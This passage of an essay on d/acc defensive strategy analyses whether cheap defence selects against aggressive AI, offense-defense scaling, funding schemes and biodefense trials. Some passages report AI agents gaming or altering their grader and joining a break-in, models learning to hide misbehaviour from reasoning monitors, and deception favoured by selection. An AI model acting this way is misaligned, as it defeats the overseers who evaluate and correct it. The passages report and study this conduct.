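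They borrow the idea that evolution can be more or less Darwinian from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In the clearest cases, offspring inherit their parents' traits with small random changes, and the offspring better suited to their surroundings reproduce more. AI developers, however, copy ideas from rivals, replace whole designs at once, and choose what to release with some understanding of the likely results. The more such foresight directs the process, the less Darwinian it is.

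Boudry and Friederich think domestication is a better model. They call animals domesticated when people control which ones reproduce. Dog breeders have often killed aggressive dogs or kept them from breeding, so the competition to reproduce favored gentle dogs. This selection meets all of Lewontin's conditions and produces nearly the opposite of selfishness. It also seems to have changed the animals' dispositions, since spaniels stay gentle even when their owners aren't watching.

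But breeders have also produced fighting dogs, and an army could select AI systems for killing. Boudry and Friederich therefore warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". The result of domestication depends on what the breeders want, so d/acc would have to work through designers and buyers, whereas under blind selection cheap defense acts directly on aggressors by making their attacks fail. If air defenses shot down nearly every attack drone, armies would have less reason to buy such drones and manufacturers would have less reason to improve them. But an army might instead order a drone that can evade the defenses. Cheap defense would then reduce the number of aggressive machines only if building a better attacker was too expensive or too difficult.

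Boudry and Friederich point to aviation and nuclear power to show that fierce competition can make a technology safer. Airlines with poor safety records lose passengers and face lawsuits. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures at the airline, and the resulting costs contributed to its bankruptcy.

An airline's customers, however, are on the plane, so they have a strong interest in its safety. A person who hires an AI agent to defraud strangers is not one of its victims and may prefer the most ruthless agent on the market. Buterin's proposal to make users of AI legally liable for harm would give buyers a reason to choose systems that don't harm others.

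Boudry and Friederich acknowledge two other differences between AI and aircraft or reactors. AI has far more uses, so regulators cannot easily list everything that might go wrong, and engineers understand much less about its inner workings. Boudry and Friederich answer the second worry by pointing out that breeders shaped plants and animals for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some of those experiments went badly (some new potato varieties were poisonous, for example), but ignorance of the mechanism did not make the selection blind.

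Boudry and Friederich still agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which AI systems begin to copy themselves without human supervision. Such systems would resemble domestic animals that had gone feral, and competition for computing power and money could make them selfish and eager to dominate. Even then, Boudry and Friederich think that intelligent systems might plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection.

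Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, is more optimistic. He argues that living things have drives to survive and compete because they must constantly maintain themselves, and those that failed to do so died out. Language models produce things for people and get their goals from users' prompts. In his view, they therefore have no drive to dominate anyone.

Even if he is right, an agent can attack without such a drive. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites an OpenAI evaluation of roughly 1,200 AI agents. The agents spent much of their effort working out how the grading system operated or trying to trick or alter it. About 700 also joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A task and a grading system were apparently enough to lead to an attack. Resources and self-preservation are also useful for almost any goal,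 an argument that Boudry and Friederich mention but leave outside the scope of their paper. Conditional aggressors could therefore appear without deliberate breeding or natural selection.

### When breeders cannot see what they are choosing

Domestication can shape dispositions only if breeders can recognize the ones they want. Unlike a dog, an advanced AI system might know why it is being watched and behave gently until the test was over. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI system would hide its selfishness only if it was already selfish, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. They also think designers would probably notice if each generation became slightly more selfish than the last.

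The first reply is a good answer to Hendrycks, who claims that selection creates selfishness. But it doesn't help d/acc much, because breeders cannot remove a conditional aggressor they cannot detect, whatever made it one.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) gives a reason to take the problem more seriously. In its model, AI systems design their successors, and a system's fitness is the amount of computing power people give to those successors. Fitness need not rise over time, because a system could keep designing worse successors. But Harris proves that the population's fitness approaches the highest level it can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every system has at least some minimum chance of reproducing a locked copy of itself.

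Harris then considers what happens if people reward both real usefulness and success at deceiving them. In a hypothetical case, a system that earns 8 points for usefulness and 3 for deception beats an honest one that earns 9 for usefulness. Selection therefore favors deception as well as ability, even though the people selecting want only ability. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgment. That would make deception less rewarding, but a performance test might not reveal what a system would do given a chance to attack. His model also leaves out systems that observe people and then change how they design their successors, as a clever conditional aggressor might.

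Lo and Zhao ask when selection would favor AI systems that help people even though helping slows their own reproduction. They answer that helping works like insurance. Copies of the same AI system often share software and hardware, so one failure can disable many of them at once. If people then restore the copies that have been helpful, helpfulness protects the whole lineage, which makes up for the slower reproduction.

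A simplified example, again with invented numbers, shows how this could work. In an ordinary year, each selfish copy leaves two copies for the next year and each helpful copy leaves one. In one year out of ten, a failure destroys all the selfish copies, but people restore all the helpful ones. A lineage of only selfish copies dies out at the first failure, and the lineage that grows fastest in the long run has 20 percent helpful copies. But if people also restore more than about 18 percent of the selfish copies by mistake, the fastest-growing lineage has no helpful copies at all.

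Lo and Zhao find such a threshold in their own model, where people must be accurate enough about whom they restore. They also find that AI systems' ability to restore themselves must stay below a limit, because a lineage that can recover without people has no reason to please them. People may also stop judging AI systems, since judging takes work and those who leave it to others still share in the benefits.

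Punishing bad behavior has similar problems. Lo and Zhao show that when evaluation is imperfect, penalties have to be strong enough to discourage selfishness but not so strong that faking or evasion becomes the better strategy. They cite an experiment in which researchers penalized AI models for misbehavior visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models learned to hide the misbehavior instead of giving it up. Lo and Zhao also find that even when control produces helpful systems, those systems gradually become less helpful after the restrictions end, unless people keep rewarding helpfulness.

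### Restraint without conversion

The claim that cheap defense restrains aggressors holds up well, provided that the defense is reliable and potential attackers can tell that attacking would not benefit them. It applies to the patient ruler, to the AI agent whose only rule is not to get caught, and to systems with no drive to dominate. The restraint begins as soon as the defense is in place, without waiting centuries for shares of resources to change, but it lasts only as long as the defense does.

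Defense changes agents' dispositions only in some circumstances. Hostile agents become a smaller share of the population if they are too impatient to wait, or if staying ready to attack takes a lot of resources and defenses rarely lapse. Designers and buyers can also replace hostile agents with peaceful ones, but only if they want peaceful agents, can recognize them, and keep rewarding them. Defense that takes few resources may make buyers less interested in aggressive systems, but it does not help them see which systems are waiting to attack.

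The choice of defensive technology can affect how many resources an agent needs to stay ready to attack. An air filter cannot be turned into a weapon, so someone who wants to spread disease has to develop that ability separately. A tool that finds flaws in software can be used for attack as well as defense. If d/acc is meant to change which agents flourish, and not only how they behave, its funders have another reason to prefer technologies like the air filter.

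## Choosing and funding defensive technologies

The air filter is an easy case. For d/acc to change which agents flourish, funders must also judge technologies that nobody has built yet, and their money must change which of those technologies arrive first.

### Hard cases

Buterin's standard in *d/acc* is that tools should protect better than they destroy, so a tool can pass even if criminals sometimes use it. Some important technologies are hard to classify by this standard.

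Nuclear power could count as defense because a country with its own reactors and fuel can keep generating electricity when a hostile neighbor cuts off its gas. But the machines that enrich uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs, and making reactor fuel already takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. A country could buy its fuel abroad instead, but it would then depend on a long supply chain of the sort Buterin wants people to be able to live without. Solar panels and batteries, which he recommends for both growth and resilience, are easier to count as defensive.

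The effect of a missile shield depends on its owner's other weapons. Interceptors destroy only incoming missiles, but a state with a good enough shield could attack others without fearing retaliation. This is partly why the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defenses in 1972.

Vaccine researchers often have to grow dangerous viruses to test their work. Governments also regarded the virus research that Buterin links to Covid as a form of protection. Such research can do as much damage as an attack, even if nobody involved has aggressive intentions. A method that needs only a virus's genetic sequence would be a safer choice for a d/acc funder than one that needs the live virus.

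Vulnerability finders, which are programs that search software for flaws, are harder still, because they give attackers and defenders the same list.

Buterin replies that such borderline cases do not defeat the principle. Tax officials distinguish business expenses from private ones, even though some dinners are both. This is a good defense of a grant program, which can reject anything doubtful and still have plenty to fund. But the doubtful technologies may also be the most powerful. A funder who avoided vulnerability finders would leave them to companies and armed forces, which might design them for attack.

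### When more investment helps the attacker

*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) treats an attacker's expected success as a function of what each side invests, and shows that it can change a great deal when both investments grow together. People often miss this because they state the offense-defense balance as a fixed ratio, such as three dollars of attack for every dollar of defense, which implies that nothing changes if both sides double their spending.

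For example, if a wall covers only half a border, attackers can walk around it, so doubling its length makes it much more than twice as useful. Before the Second World War, France built the Maginot Line along part of its eastern border but did not extend it along the border with Belgium, apparently in part because of the expense. Germany's plan of attack exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think the defenders would plausibly have done better if both sides had had twice the resources.

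Their model of cyberattacks concerns zero days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender does not. A system contains *N* flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find *A* of them and the defender enough to find *D*, and each side finds a random selection. The expected number of zero days is:

*E*[*S*] = min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed *N*. The rest is the proportion that the defender has missed. With ten flaws and equal effort on both sides, the formula gives these results:

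| Flaws each side finds | Proportion the defender misses | Expected zero days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| 3 | 70% | 2.1 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| 8 | 20% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 0% | 0 |

When both sides search little, they rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to use. With enough searching, the defender finds nearly everything. If each side starts with one flaw, a new tool that makes both five times as effective raises the number of zero days from 0.9 to 2.5, while one that makes both ten times as effective eliminates them. The same kind of tool can therefore help either side, depending on how good it is and how much searching people did before.

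Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of invasions. In the model, an army can attack a border at ten points, each with room for one unit of troops from each side, and attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength at a point to break through. If each side has one unit in total, the defender has to spread it across all ten points while the attacker sends its whole unit to one, and 0.8 units get through. If each side has three units in total, 1.2 get through, and if each has five, none do.

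The results of these models depend mostly on two conditions. A defender who fully covers a point can hold it, and a defender with enough resources can cover every point. Missile defense probably fails the second condition. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider a warship that fires interceptors at incoming missiles. If it fires one at each missile and 80 percent of interceptors work, two of every ten missiles get through, so an attack with a hundred missiles lands twenty. The ship could fire more interceptors at each missile, but that would mean outspending the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that any number of interceptors could form a barrier without gaps, because the interceptors would get in one another's way. They are less sure about swarms of drones, since a defending drone can hover in place and take on several attackers in turn.

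They consider the short-term effect of vulnerability finders ambiguous. Automated tools may find the same flaws more often than human experts do, which would help defenders. If attackers and defenders made equal effort and found exactly the same flaws, no zero days would remain, whatever the level of effort. The model also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws and that a flaw stops being useful to attackers once a defender finds it. Many organizations install patches months late, so the real turning point probably comes later than the table indicates.

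Funders can use the model to ask whether defenders can realistically cover everything they need to protect, which is more useful than asking whether a tool is defensive in the abstract. A program that both finds and repairs flaws brings full coverage closer. The outlook for air filters is encouraging because the number of indoor rooms is finite, though very large. However, Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with pathogens to later research.

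A defensive technology that only partly offsets a strong offensive advantage could leave states worse off until further progress gives defense a strong advantage. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a strong advantage, because a little spending on arms deters attack. When offense has a strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and relatively small. They do worst in between, where deterrence requires heavy spending and the wars that still happen are large. This pattern probably doesn't carry over to engineered diseases, because being easy to start doesn't make a pandemic small.

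### Spreading some technologies and restricting others

Funding defense can also give attackers new capabilities sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offense. The measure that matters for d/acc is the defensive lead, which is how long defenders have a protection before attackers have the matching capability. Suppose a grant gives defenders an automatic software repair tool three years sooner, but attackers learn enough from the research to get their own tool two years sooner. The lead grows by only one year. If attackers get their tool four years sooner, the grant has shortened the lead by a year, even though every project it paid for was defensive.

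In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that governments should spread technologies that favor defense and restrict those that favor attack, much as they already restrict the materials for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This would address a weakness of d/acc, which can fund defensive technologies but has no means of restricting offensive ones.

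It also requires better judgment from the people doing the sorting, because a government that misjudges a technology may take a protective tool away from everyone who needs it, while a funder who misjudges a project wastes a grant. Buterin also objects that safety rules normally exempt a government's own armed forces and the companies that work closely with them, and he thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe. CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* also quotes him as worrying that big political campaigns can produce authoritarian and fragile solutions.

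However, he supports some restrictions. The Argentine news site iProUP reports that in October 2026 he backed Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, for leaving advanced cyberattack skills out of the training data of its model Kimi 3.1. He argued that restricting what people can do with a model is much less serious than restricting who can use it. He fears a society in which credentials and nationality determine a person's access to AI. He also wants programmers to have more time to check old code and to formally verify new code, which means producing a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification.

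Seven months earlier he had dismissed guardrails that make models refuse dangerous requests, because users can easily get around them. The two positions are compatible if teaching a model a missing skill is harder than getting past its refusals. But if Moonshot lets people download the new model's parameters, as it did with its earlier Kimi K3, attackers can try to train the skill back in. Security teams that want to test their own systems also lose the skill. Moonshot's restraint also doesn't change other companies' models. iProUP cites a test by British and American government institutes in which K3 scored 32.2 percent at exploiting software flaws, while the leading closed American models averaged 76.2 percent.

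### Why markets underfund shared protection

Suppose a laboratory could design a cheap monitor that detects new viruses in the air. The design work would cost $1 million, and each of a city's million residents would gain $3 worth of safety. The city would gain $3 million, but no resident would pay $1 million for a benefit of $3, and each would do best to wait for the others to pay. Economists call something a public good if everyone can use it once it exists and nobody can easily charge for it.

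A patent could solve the laboratory's problem by letting it charge for the design. But Buterin wants such designs to be open, so that people can check them and no company controls them. He admits that a program that tries to remove central points of control also removes many ways of making money. Most leading projects in areas such as vaccines and brain-computer interfaces are proprietary. In his view, keeping this work proprietary damages public trust and makes teams compete with each other, when it matters more to have protection ready before superintelligent AI arrives.

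He takes two objections to public funding seriously. Governments have used public goods as an excuse for heavy-handed central planning, and funders tend to pay for what sounds good or for people they know. The second problem especially affects defense, because nobody sees an epidemic that was prevented. Much of his work on funding tries to avoid both problems.

#### Quadratic funding

Buterin helped to design quadratic funding, in which ordinary donors decide how to distribute a large matching fund. If donors give a project the amounts *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on, the project's total is:

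(√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

The matching fund pays the difference between this total and the donations. Here are three invented projects that each raised $100:

| Project | Donations | Sum of square roots | Total | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air monitor | 100 people give $1 | 100 | $10,000 | $9,900 |
| Encryption library | 4 people give $25 | 20 | $400 | $300 |
| Fire-resistant cable | 1 person gives $100 | 10 | $100 | $0 |

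The full matches come to $10,200. If the fund holds only $1,020, one simple solution is to pay a tenth of each match, so the air monitor gets $990 and the encryption library gets $30.

The square roots offset the incentive to underpay for public goods. If *R* is the sum of the square roots of the donations, the project receives *R*² in total. When a person has given *c*, her next dollar raises that total by about *R*/√*c* dollars, or about $100 for a donor to the air monitor. A self-interested donor keeps giving until her own benefit from those extra dollars falls to $1, which happens when another dollar of project funding is worth √*c*/*R* dollars to her. These values add up to $1 across all donors, so the project grows until another dollar of funding produces a dollar of combined benefit, which is the efficient level.

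This result holds only if the fund can pay the matches in full and donors act independently. If one person splits a $100 donation evenly across 100 fake accounts, the cable receives $10,000 instead of $100. Quadratic funding therefore needs something like the digital passport described earlier.

Buterin reports that letting donors choose which projects get funded tends to become a popularity contest, even when the donors are honest. Projects have to put a lot of effort into campaigning, and applications that people see every day get money while the obscure code they depend on gets nothing. Optimism, a blockchain project, instead lets a smaller group of experts reward work that has already proved useful. This makes popularity less important but personal ties to the experts more important.

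#### Deep funding

Deep funding, Buterin's more recent attempt to solve these problems, starts from the observation that people answer very large questions badly. In a well-known study, people said they would pay roughly $80 to save birds, whether it was 2,000 birds or 200,000. Jurors would probably do no better if asked what a software library is worth to humanity.

The procedure has four steps:

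1. Organizers draw a graph showing which projects contributed to which others.
2. Each juror receives a small random sample of narrow questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C, and by how much.
3. Anyone can submit an AI model that estimates the answers for the whole graph, including the many questions no juror saw.
4. The organizers combine the models, giving them whatever weights best match the jurors' answers, and use the result to divide the credit.

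Suppose a funder gives $100 for a secure messaging program. The final estimates assign 40 percent of the credit to the program's developers and 60 percent to two libraries it uses, one for encryption and one for displaying text. The encryption library contributes three times as much as the display library, so the developers get $40, the encryption library $45 and the display library $15. If a third of the encryption library's success is due to an older mathematical library, $15 of its $45 goes to that project, which most users of the messaging program have never heard of.

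In deep funding, jurors answer few questions, so they can think about each one for a long time, and no single AI model controls the outcome. But the method divides credit among things that already exist, while a d/acc funder who wants to change the order in which technologies arrive has to pay for things that don't exist yet. The prospect of a later reward may help if developers can find support in the meantime. Deep funding also measures how much a project contributed to an outcome, but not whether it would help attackers just as much, so somebody still has to choose the outcomes carefully.

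### Making owners pay for weak defenses

Liability could bring in private money without anyone choosing projects. Buterin would put liability mainly on AI users because they decide what the AI does. Since some users are anonymous or have little money, he also accepts liability for companies that offer AI as a service and, more cautiously, for developers. He compares this to a tax on control because a developer who keeps control over a system would have to use some of that control to prevent harm.

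Another idea, which Buterin calls underexplored, is to also hold the owners or operators of equipment liable if an AI system hacks into it and uses it in a catastrophe. Suppose a company sees a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that an AI system will take over its servers and use them to do $50 million of damage. Its expected liability is $50,000 a year, so it would gain from any security measure that removed the risk for less. The law wouldn't need to specify the measure. Buterin thinks this would push owners of computers and biological equipment everywhere to secure them. He mentions Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising as a similar incentive to defend against misleading information.

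This flexibility addresses a problem he saw in SB-1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Soon afterward, the Chinese company DeepSeek produced a leading model for a reported $6 million. A rule based on damage doesn't become outdated when training costs fall.

Liability has less effect on those who cannot pay. If the company with the servers owns only $2 million, it can lose no more than that, so its expected bill falls from $50,000 to $2,000. The worst catastrophes would exceed almost anyone's assets. Mandatory insurance might help with moderately large losses, though insurers can go bankrupt too. Buterin acknowledges that armed forces would mostly escape liability. Liability may also be unfair to the owner of hacked equipment, who is a victim of the attack.

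In the growth model used earlier, spending on defense slows peaceful agents' growth, which helps aggressors. A liability rule avoids this if it also applies to aggressors' equipment. If aggressors can keep their servers in countries that don't enforce the rule, peaceful owners bear the whole burden, although better security also makes attacks on them less likely to succeed.

### Who has paid

Buterin's largest gift was partly accidental. In 2021 the creators of Shiba Inu, a joke cryptocurrency, sent him half of its supply for publicity, and the coins' value on paper soon passed $1 billion. He sold some and gave the rest in equal parts to CryptoRelief, an Indian medical charity, and the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks to human survival. According to MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026), he expected the institute to get at most $25 million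 for its coins, but it got about $500 million.

The Future of Life Institute used the gift to start a $25 million grant program to reduce existential risk. The institute has since concentrated on cultural and political action, arguing that progress in AI makes this necessary and that someone has to counter AI companies' lobbying. Buterin prefers to build defenses. He made the donation before d/acc had a name, but it shows a risk of funding an organization instead of a project, which is that the organization may change its view of what works.

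Balvi, a fund that Buterin created with money returned by CryptoRelief, supports work on Covid and other airborne diseases on the condition that the work is open. This lets other laboratories check and reuse it. Buterin reports that several grantees have built successful businesses on open-source work. Openness works very well for air filters, but it would be a bad requirement for research on dangerous viruses, because attackers can read open results too.

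Entrepreneur First, an investor that backs people before they have founded a company, started a program in 2024 for people founding defensive technology companies. Startups can grow quickly without further donations, but they need customers, so they are more likely to produce protection that individual buyers want than protection that benefits everyone equally.

In a post on X in March 2026, Buterin said that his recent funding decisions included about $40 million for defensive work. CryptoPotato says the money is for research on secure hardware and systems that could improve privacy and cybersecurity. MEXC adds that a large part is for hardware, and iProUP includes biodefense. These reports describe intentions, and it is too early to expect much from hardware research that began so recently. Buterin also said in September that he was betting about 90 percent of his wealth on AI not destroying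 the security of cryptocurrency. That is an investment, not a grant, but it gives him a personal interest in computer security, which may help explain why so much of the money goes there.

A larger sum comes from money left unclaimed after a 2016 theft. An attacker drained millions of dollars' worth of cryptocurrency from TheDAO, an investment fund on Ethereum that had raised over $150 million. Ethereum's users then changed the blockchain to return most of the money. The unclaimed part has since grown greatly in value, and Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum OGs to Create a $220M Security Fund from TheDAO* (2026) reports a plan to spend it on making Ethereum safer.

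Governments have paid for similar work. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, offered nearly $30 million in prizes in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Teams built systems that find and repair software flaws automatically, and the finalists had to make their systems open source. Finding flaws can help attackers as well as defenders. DARPA made the technology more useful to defenders by rewarding repairs as well as discoveries, though attackers can download the systems too.

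The results so far are mostly counts of completed work. The Ethereum Foundation (2026) says that independent researchers in its ETH Rangers program reported or cataloged over 785 vulnerabilities, bugs and demonstrations of attacks, helped recover or freeze over $5.8 million, and identified about 100 state operatives. These results are useful, and the recovered money is easy to value. The count of flaws is harder to interpret, because a minor bug counts as much as one that could have emptied thousands of accounts.

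### What would have happened without the money

A grant deserves credit only for the difference it makes, not for everything the resulting tool ever does. If a defensive tool arrives in 2032 with a grant and would otherwise have arrived in 2035, the grant adds three years of protection. If there was also a 60 percent chance that someone else would have paid for the same work on the same schedule, the expected gain falls to 1.2 years.

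By this standard, some of the ETH Rangers' findings probably have little value. Ethereum holds a lot of money, and companies that build on it already have reasons to pay people who find flaws, so other researchers would have found some of the 785 items soon afterward. A grant for an open design that no company could profit from is more likely to make a difference, because fewer people would have paid for it otherwise. The best projects for d/acc to fund may therefore be those with the weakest commercial prospects, provided that the prospects are weak because the designs are open and not because the projects don't work.

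In 2009, donors committed $1.5 billion to pay manufacturers more for pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder compared the results with those for a rotavirus vaccine that had no such commitment. In the countries concerned, use of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the global rate almost five years faster. The two vaccines differ in other ways, so the commitment may not explain the whole difference. Companies were also already close to finishing suitable pneumococcal vaccines, so the money probably did more to speed up their delivery than their invention. A d/acc funder could copy this approach for air filters, which already exist, but it would be harder to copy for a defense that still has to be designed against a threat nobody has seen yet.

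## Biodefense

Clean air works against germs that nobody has identified, while nobody can finish a vaccine or test for a disease before it exists. Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues (2025), in *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics*, therefore recommend preparing buildings before an attack. The most contagious diseases tend to spread through the air, and people spend about 90 percent of their time indoors. Air cleaning also starts working before anyone notices an outbreak, and it doesn't reveal to an attacker which diseases the defenders fear most.

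The drawback is that the equipment has to run nearly every day in nearly every shared room, possibly for decades before an engineered virus appears. It therefore has to be cheaper and safer to run than emergency measures, and keep working after people lose interest in it.

### Cleaner air

People with a respiratory infection breathe out tiny particles, some of which float for hours. Engineers use equivalent air changes per hour to compare ways of removing them. A device that provides five lowers the concentration of live germs as much as replacing the room's air with clean air five times an hour.

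A high-efficiency particulate air (HEPA) filter catches 99.97 percent of particles 0.3 microns across, the size hardest to catch, but it cleans only the air that passes through it. In a laboratory test that Lerner and colleagues describe, one air change removed 85 percent of coronavirus particles. Removing 99.97 percent took seven air changes, or about 36 minutes.

Filters have done much less in occupied buildings. *High-Efficiency Particulate Air Filters to Prevent Winter Respiratory Infections in Care Homes* (Hay, Brierley and colleagues, 2026) reports the best trial so far, which randomly assigned English care homes to receive portable HEPA filters for a winter or to carry on as usual. The main results cover 91 homes and 1,158 residents. Residents with filters in their bedrooms and common rooms had 0.99 respiratory infections each per winter, compared with 1.04 for the others. After adjustment,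 the infection rate with filters was 0.92 times the rate without them (95 percent confidence interval 0.64 to 1.33). The trial therefore rules out a halving of infections but not a reduction of a quarter, which would still be worth having.

Weak airflow might explain the result. The bedroom filters ran on their quietest setting and cleaned 60 cubic meters of air an hour. In a 36-cubic-meter bedroom, that would be fewer than two air changes an hour, compared with about twelve in the laboratory test. Hay and colleagues doubt that residents would have accepted the noise and draft of stronger machines. Residents may also catch most of their infections by touch or at close range, for example from a carer leaning over them, and a filter across the room can do little to prevent that. Neglect doesn't seem to be the cause, since staff reported that the filters were on nearly every day.

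Sun, Haghnazari and colleagues (2025), in *Air Purifier Intervention for Respiratory Viral Exposure in Elementary Schools*, looked for viruses in the air of 200 American classrooms. Each had either four HEPA purifiers or four imitations that made the same noise but had no filters. In a typical classroom, the real purifiers added about 2.9 air changes an hour to the 3.3 from ventilation. If the air mixed perfectly, that should have reduced the concentration of viruses by nearly half.

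The odds of high viral exposure fell by half, but the confidence interval ran from a 92 percent reduction to a threefold increase. Classrooms with real purifiers also had about one fewer type of virus, out of a typical three. This is weak evidence that filters help. Sun and colleagues designed the analysis after the original trial, which was about asthma. Their test also detected genetic material whether or not the virus could still infect anyone.

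#### Ultraviolet light

Conventional germicidal ultraviolet light can harm skin and eyes, so installers shine it across the upper part of a room or enclose it in a machine that draws air through. *Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of such devices in the shared spaces of four Australian care homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and alternated six-week periods with the devices on and off. Over 110 weeks they counted 248 infections with the devices off and 227 with them on, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

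A second analysis tracked the running total of infections and found a statistically significant reduction of 12.2 percent. But Shoubridge and colleagues added it after the pandemic had forced them to extend the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. *Efficacy of ultraviolet germicidal irradiation (UVGI) devices* (Cornille, Luneau and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan for another randomized trial, this one in French nursing homes.

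Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a short wavelength, usually 222 nanometers. It barely penetrates living skin and eye cells but passes easily through viruses, which are much smaller. Lamps can therefore shine on a whole room while people are in it.

*222 nm far-UVC light markedly reduces the level of infectious airborne virus* (Buonanno, Kleiman and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of far-UVC lamps in an occupied room at Columbia University where staff clean mouse cages. The researchers chose the room because the used bedding constantly releases large amounts of a mouse virus that is harmless to people. With four ceiling lamps on, the air contained 99.8 percent less infectious virus, a far larger reduction than filters usually achieve. The exact figure may not apply elsewhere, since it comes from 20 samples in a room with unusual airflow.

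Far-UVC's effect on human infections is much less certain. Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues (2026), in *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections*, compared 12 Danish care homes without assigning them at random. Ten had no lamps, one had lamps in its common rooms, and one had them in common rooms and bedrooms. Infections treated in hospital were 88 percent lower in the home with lamps only in common rooms but 31 percent lower in the home that also had them in bedrooms, and the second difference could be due to chance. More lamps should not give less protection, so the homes probably differed in some other way. For example, the home with the better result cleaned its common rooms daily, while the other cleaned them weekly. At least one author is affiliated with the maker of the lamps.

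A randomized trial would give stronger evidence about far-UVC. Nix, Meeker and colleagues (2024), in *Preventing Respiratory Viral Illness Invisibly (PRiVII)*, described the plan for one in Canadian care homes. In June 2026, Kristensen and colleagues knew of only one randomized trial of far-UVC in such homes, and it was still running. Far-UVC can also turn oxygen into ozone, which irritates the lungs, so researchers are checking for side effects. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*, found no significant net increase in ozone or particles from one lamp in a poorly ventilated conference room, but the result may not hold for every installation.

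The slow pace is partly a funding problem. Blueprint Biosecurity, a nonprofit that promotes far-UVC, argues in Works in Progress' *Flipping the switch on far-UVC* (2025) that no company can afford to produce the evidence that cautious institutions expect. One company's trial would also help its competitors sell lamps, so such trials are a good candidate for d/acc money.

### Detection, tests and masks

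If cases double every three days, an outbreak detected two weeks earlier has about one twenty-fifth as many cases. Testing wastewater can provide early warning because infected people shed viruses whether or not they feel ill or see a doctor. In 2022, British laboratories found poliovirus in London's sewage before anyone there had developed paralysis, and health officials offered an extra vaccine dose to every child in the city aged one to nine.

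Those laboratories were looking for polio. Sun and colleagues found viruses in 98.5 percent of their classroom air samples, but their test covered only 19 common respiratory viruses and would have missed an unfamiliar one. Genetic sequencing can address this problem by reading whatever genetic material a sample contains, but nearly all of it comes from bacteria and other harmless sources. If one fragment in ten million came from a new virus, a laboratory would have to read a billion fragments to find about a hundred viral ones, and somebody would then have to recognize them as dangerous.

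Most sequencing programs therefore start with samples that have tested positive for a known disease. At four American airports in late 2021 and early 2022, about 16,000 arriving travelers volunteered nasal swabs for Covid testing, and laboratories sequenced the positive samples. They found one variant, BA.3, 43 days before anyone else in the United States reported it. But only about a tenth of eligible travelers took part, and the program was looking for new variants of a known virus.

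A test's value depends on how people use it. In 2021, Bernadette Young and colleagues ran a randomized trial of rapid Covid tests in 201 English schools and colleges. Some schools sent exposed students and staff home for ten days, while the others let them attend if they tested negative each day. Symptomatic infections were about equally common in both groups, so daily testing seemed a reasonable substitute for isolation. But only about 42 percent of the exposed people eligible for daily testing took part in it.

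The economist Jason Abaluck and colleagues ran the largest mask trial, with about 340,000 adults in 600 villages in Bangladesh. In half of the villages, they gave out free masks and encouraged people to wear them. Mask-wearing rose from 13 to 42 percent, and symptomatic Covid infections confirmed by blood tests fell by about 9 percent. The reduction was slightly larger in villages that received surgical masks, while the result for cloth masks was unclear. The trial measured the effect of promoting masks, and most people in the villages that received them still did not wear them properly, so a mask probably protects someone who wears it by more than 9 percent.

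### Vaccines that anyone can make

The first volunteer received Moderna's Covid vaccine about nine weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. American regulators authorized it that December. Most of the delay came from testing and manufacturing, so a faster design method would have saved little time.

In *d/acc*, Buterin imagines that by 2042 people will publish open instructions for a new vaccine within weeks, and that any modern medical facility will have the equipment to make it. The nearest project is PVX-001, a Covid vaccine from the Indian company PopVax, which Buterin's fund Balvi supports. In March 2026 it was on its way to clinical trials in Australia, according to MEXC's *Vitalik Backs PopVax’s Open-Source COVID Vaccine Push* (2026), so it had no published results in people. Covid had by then been circulating for six years.

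Corbevax, another Covid vaccine, has a longer record. Researchers in Texas designed it and left it unpatented, and the Indian company Biological E tested it in about 3,000 people, mostly by measuring immune responses. India authorized it in December 2021 and gave tens of millions of doses, mainly to children. An unpatented vaccine can therefore reach many people, but Corbevax was made by a large, experienced manufacturer and arrived a year after the first Covid vaccines. Smaller facilities would also need raw materials, trained staff and a way to prove that each batch was safe.

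### How partial defenses add up

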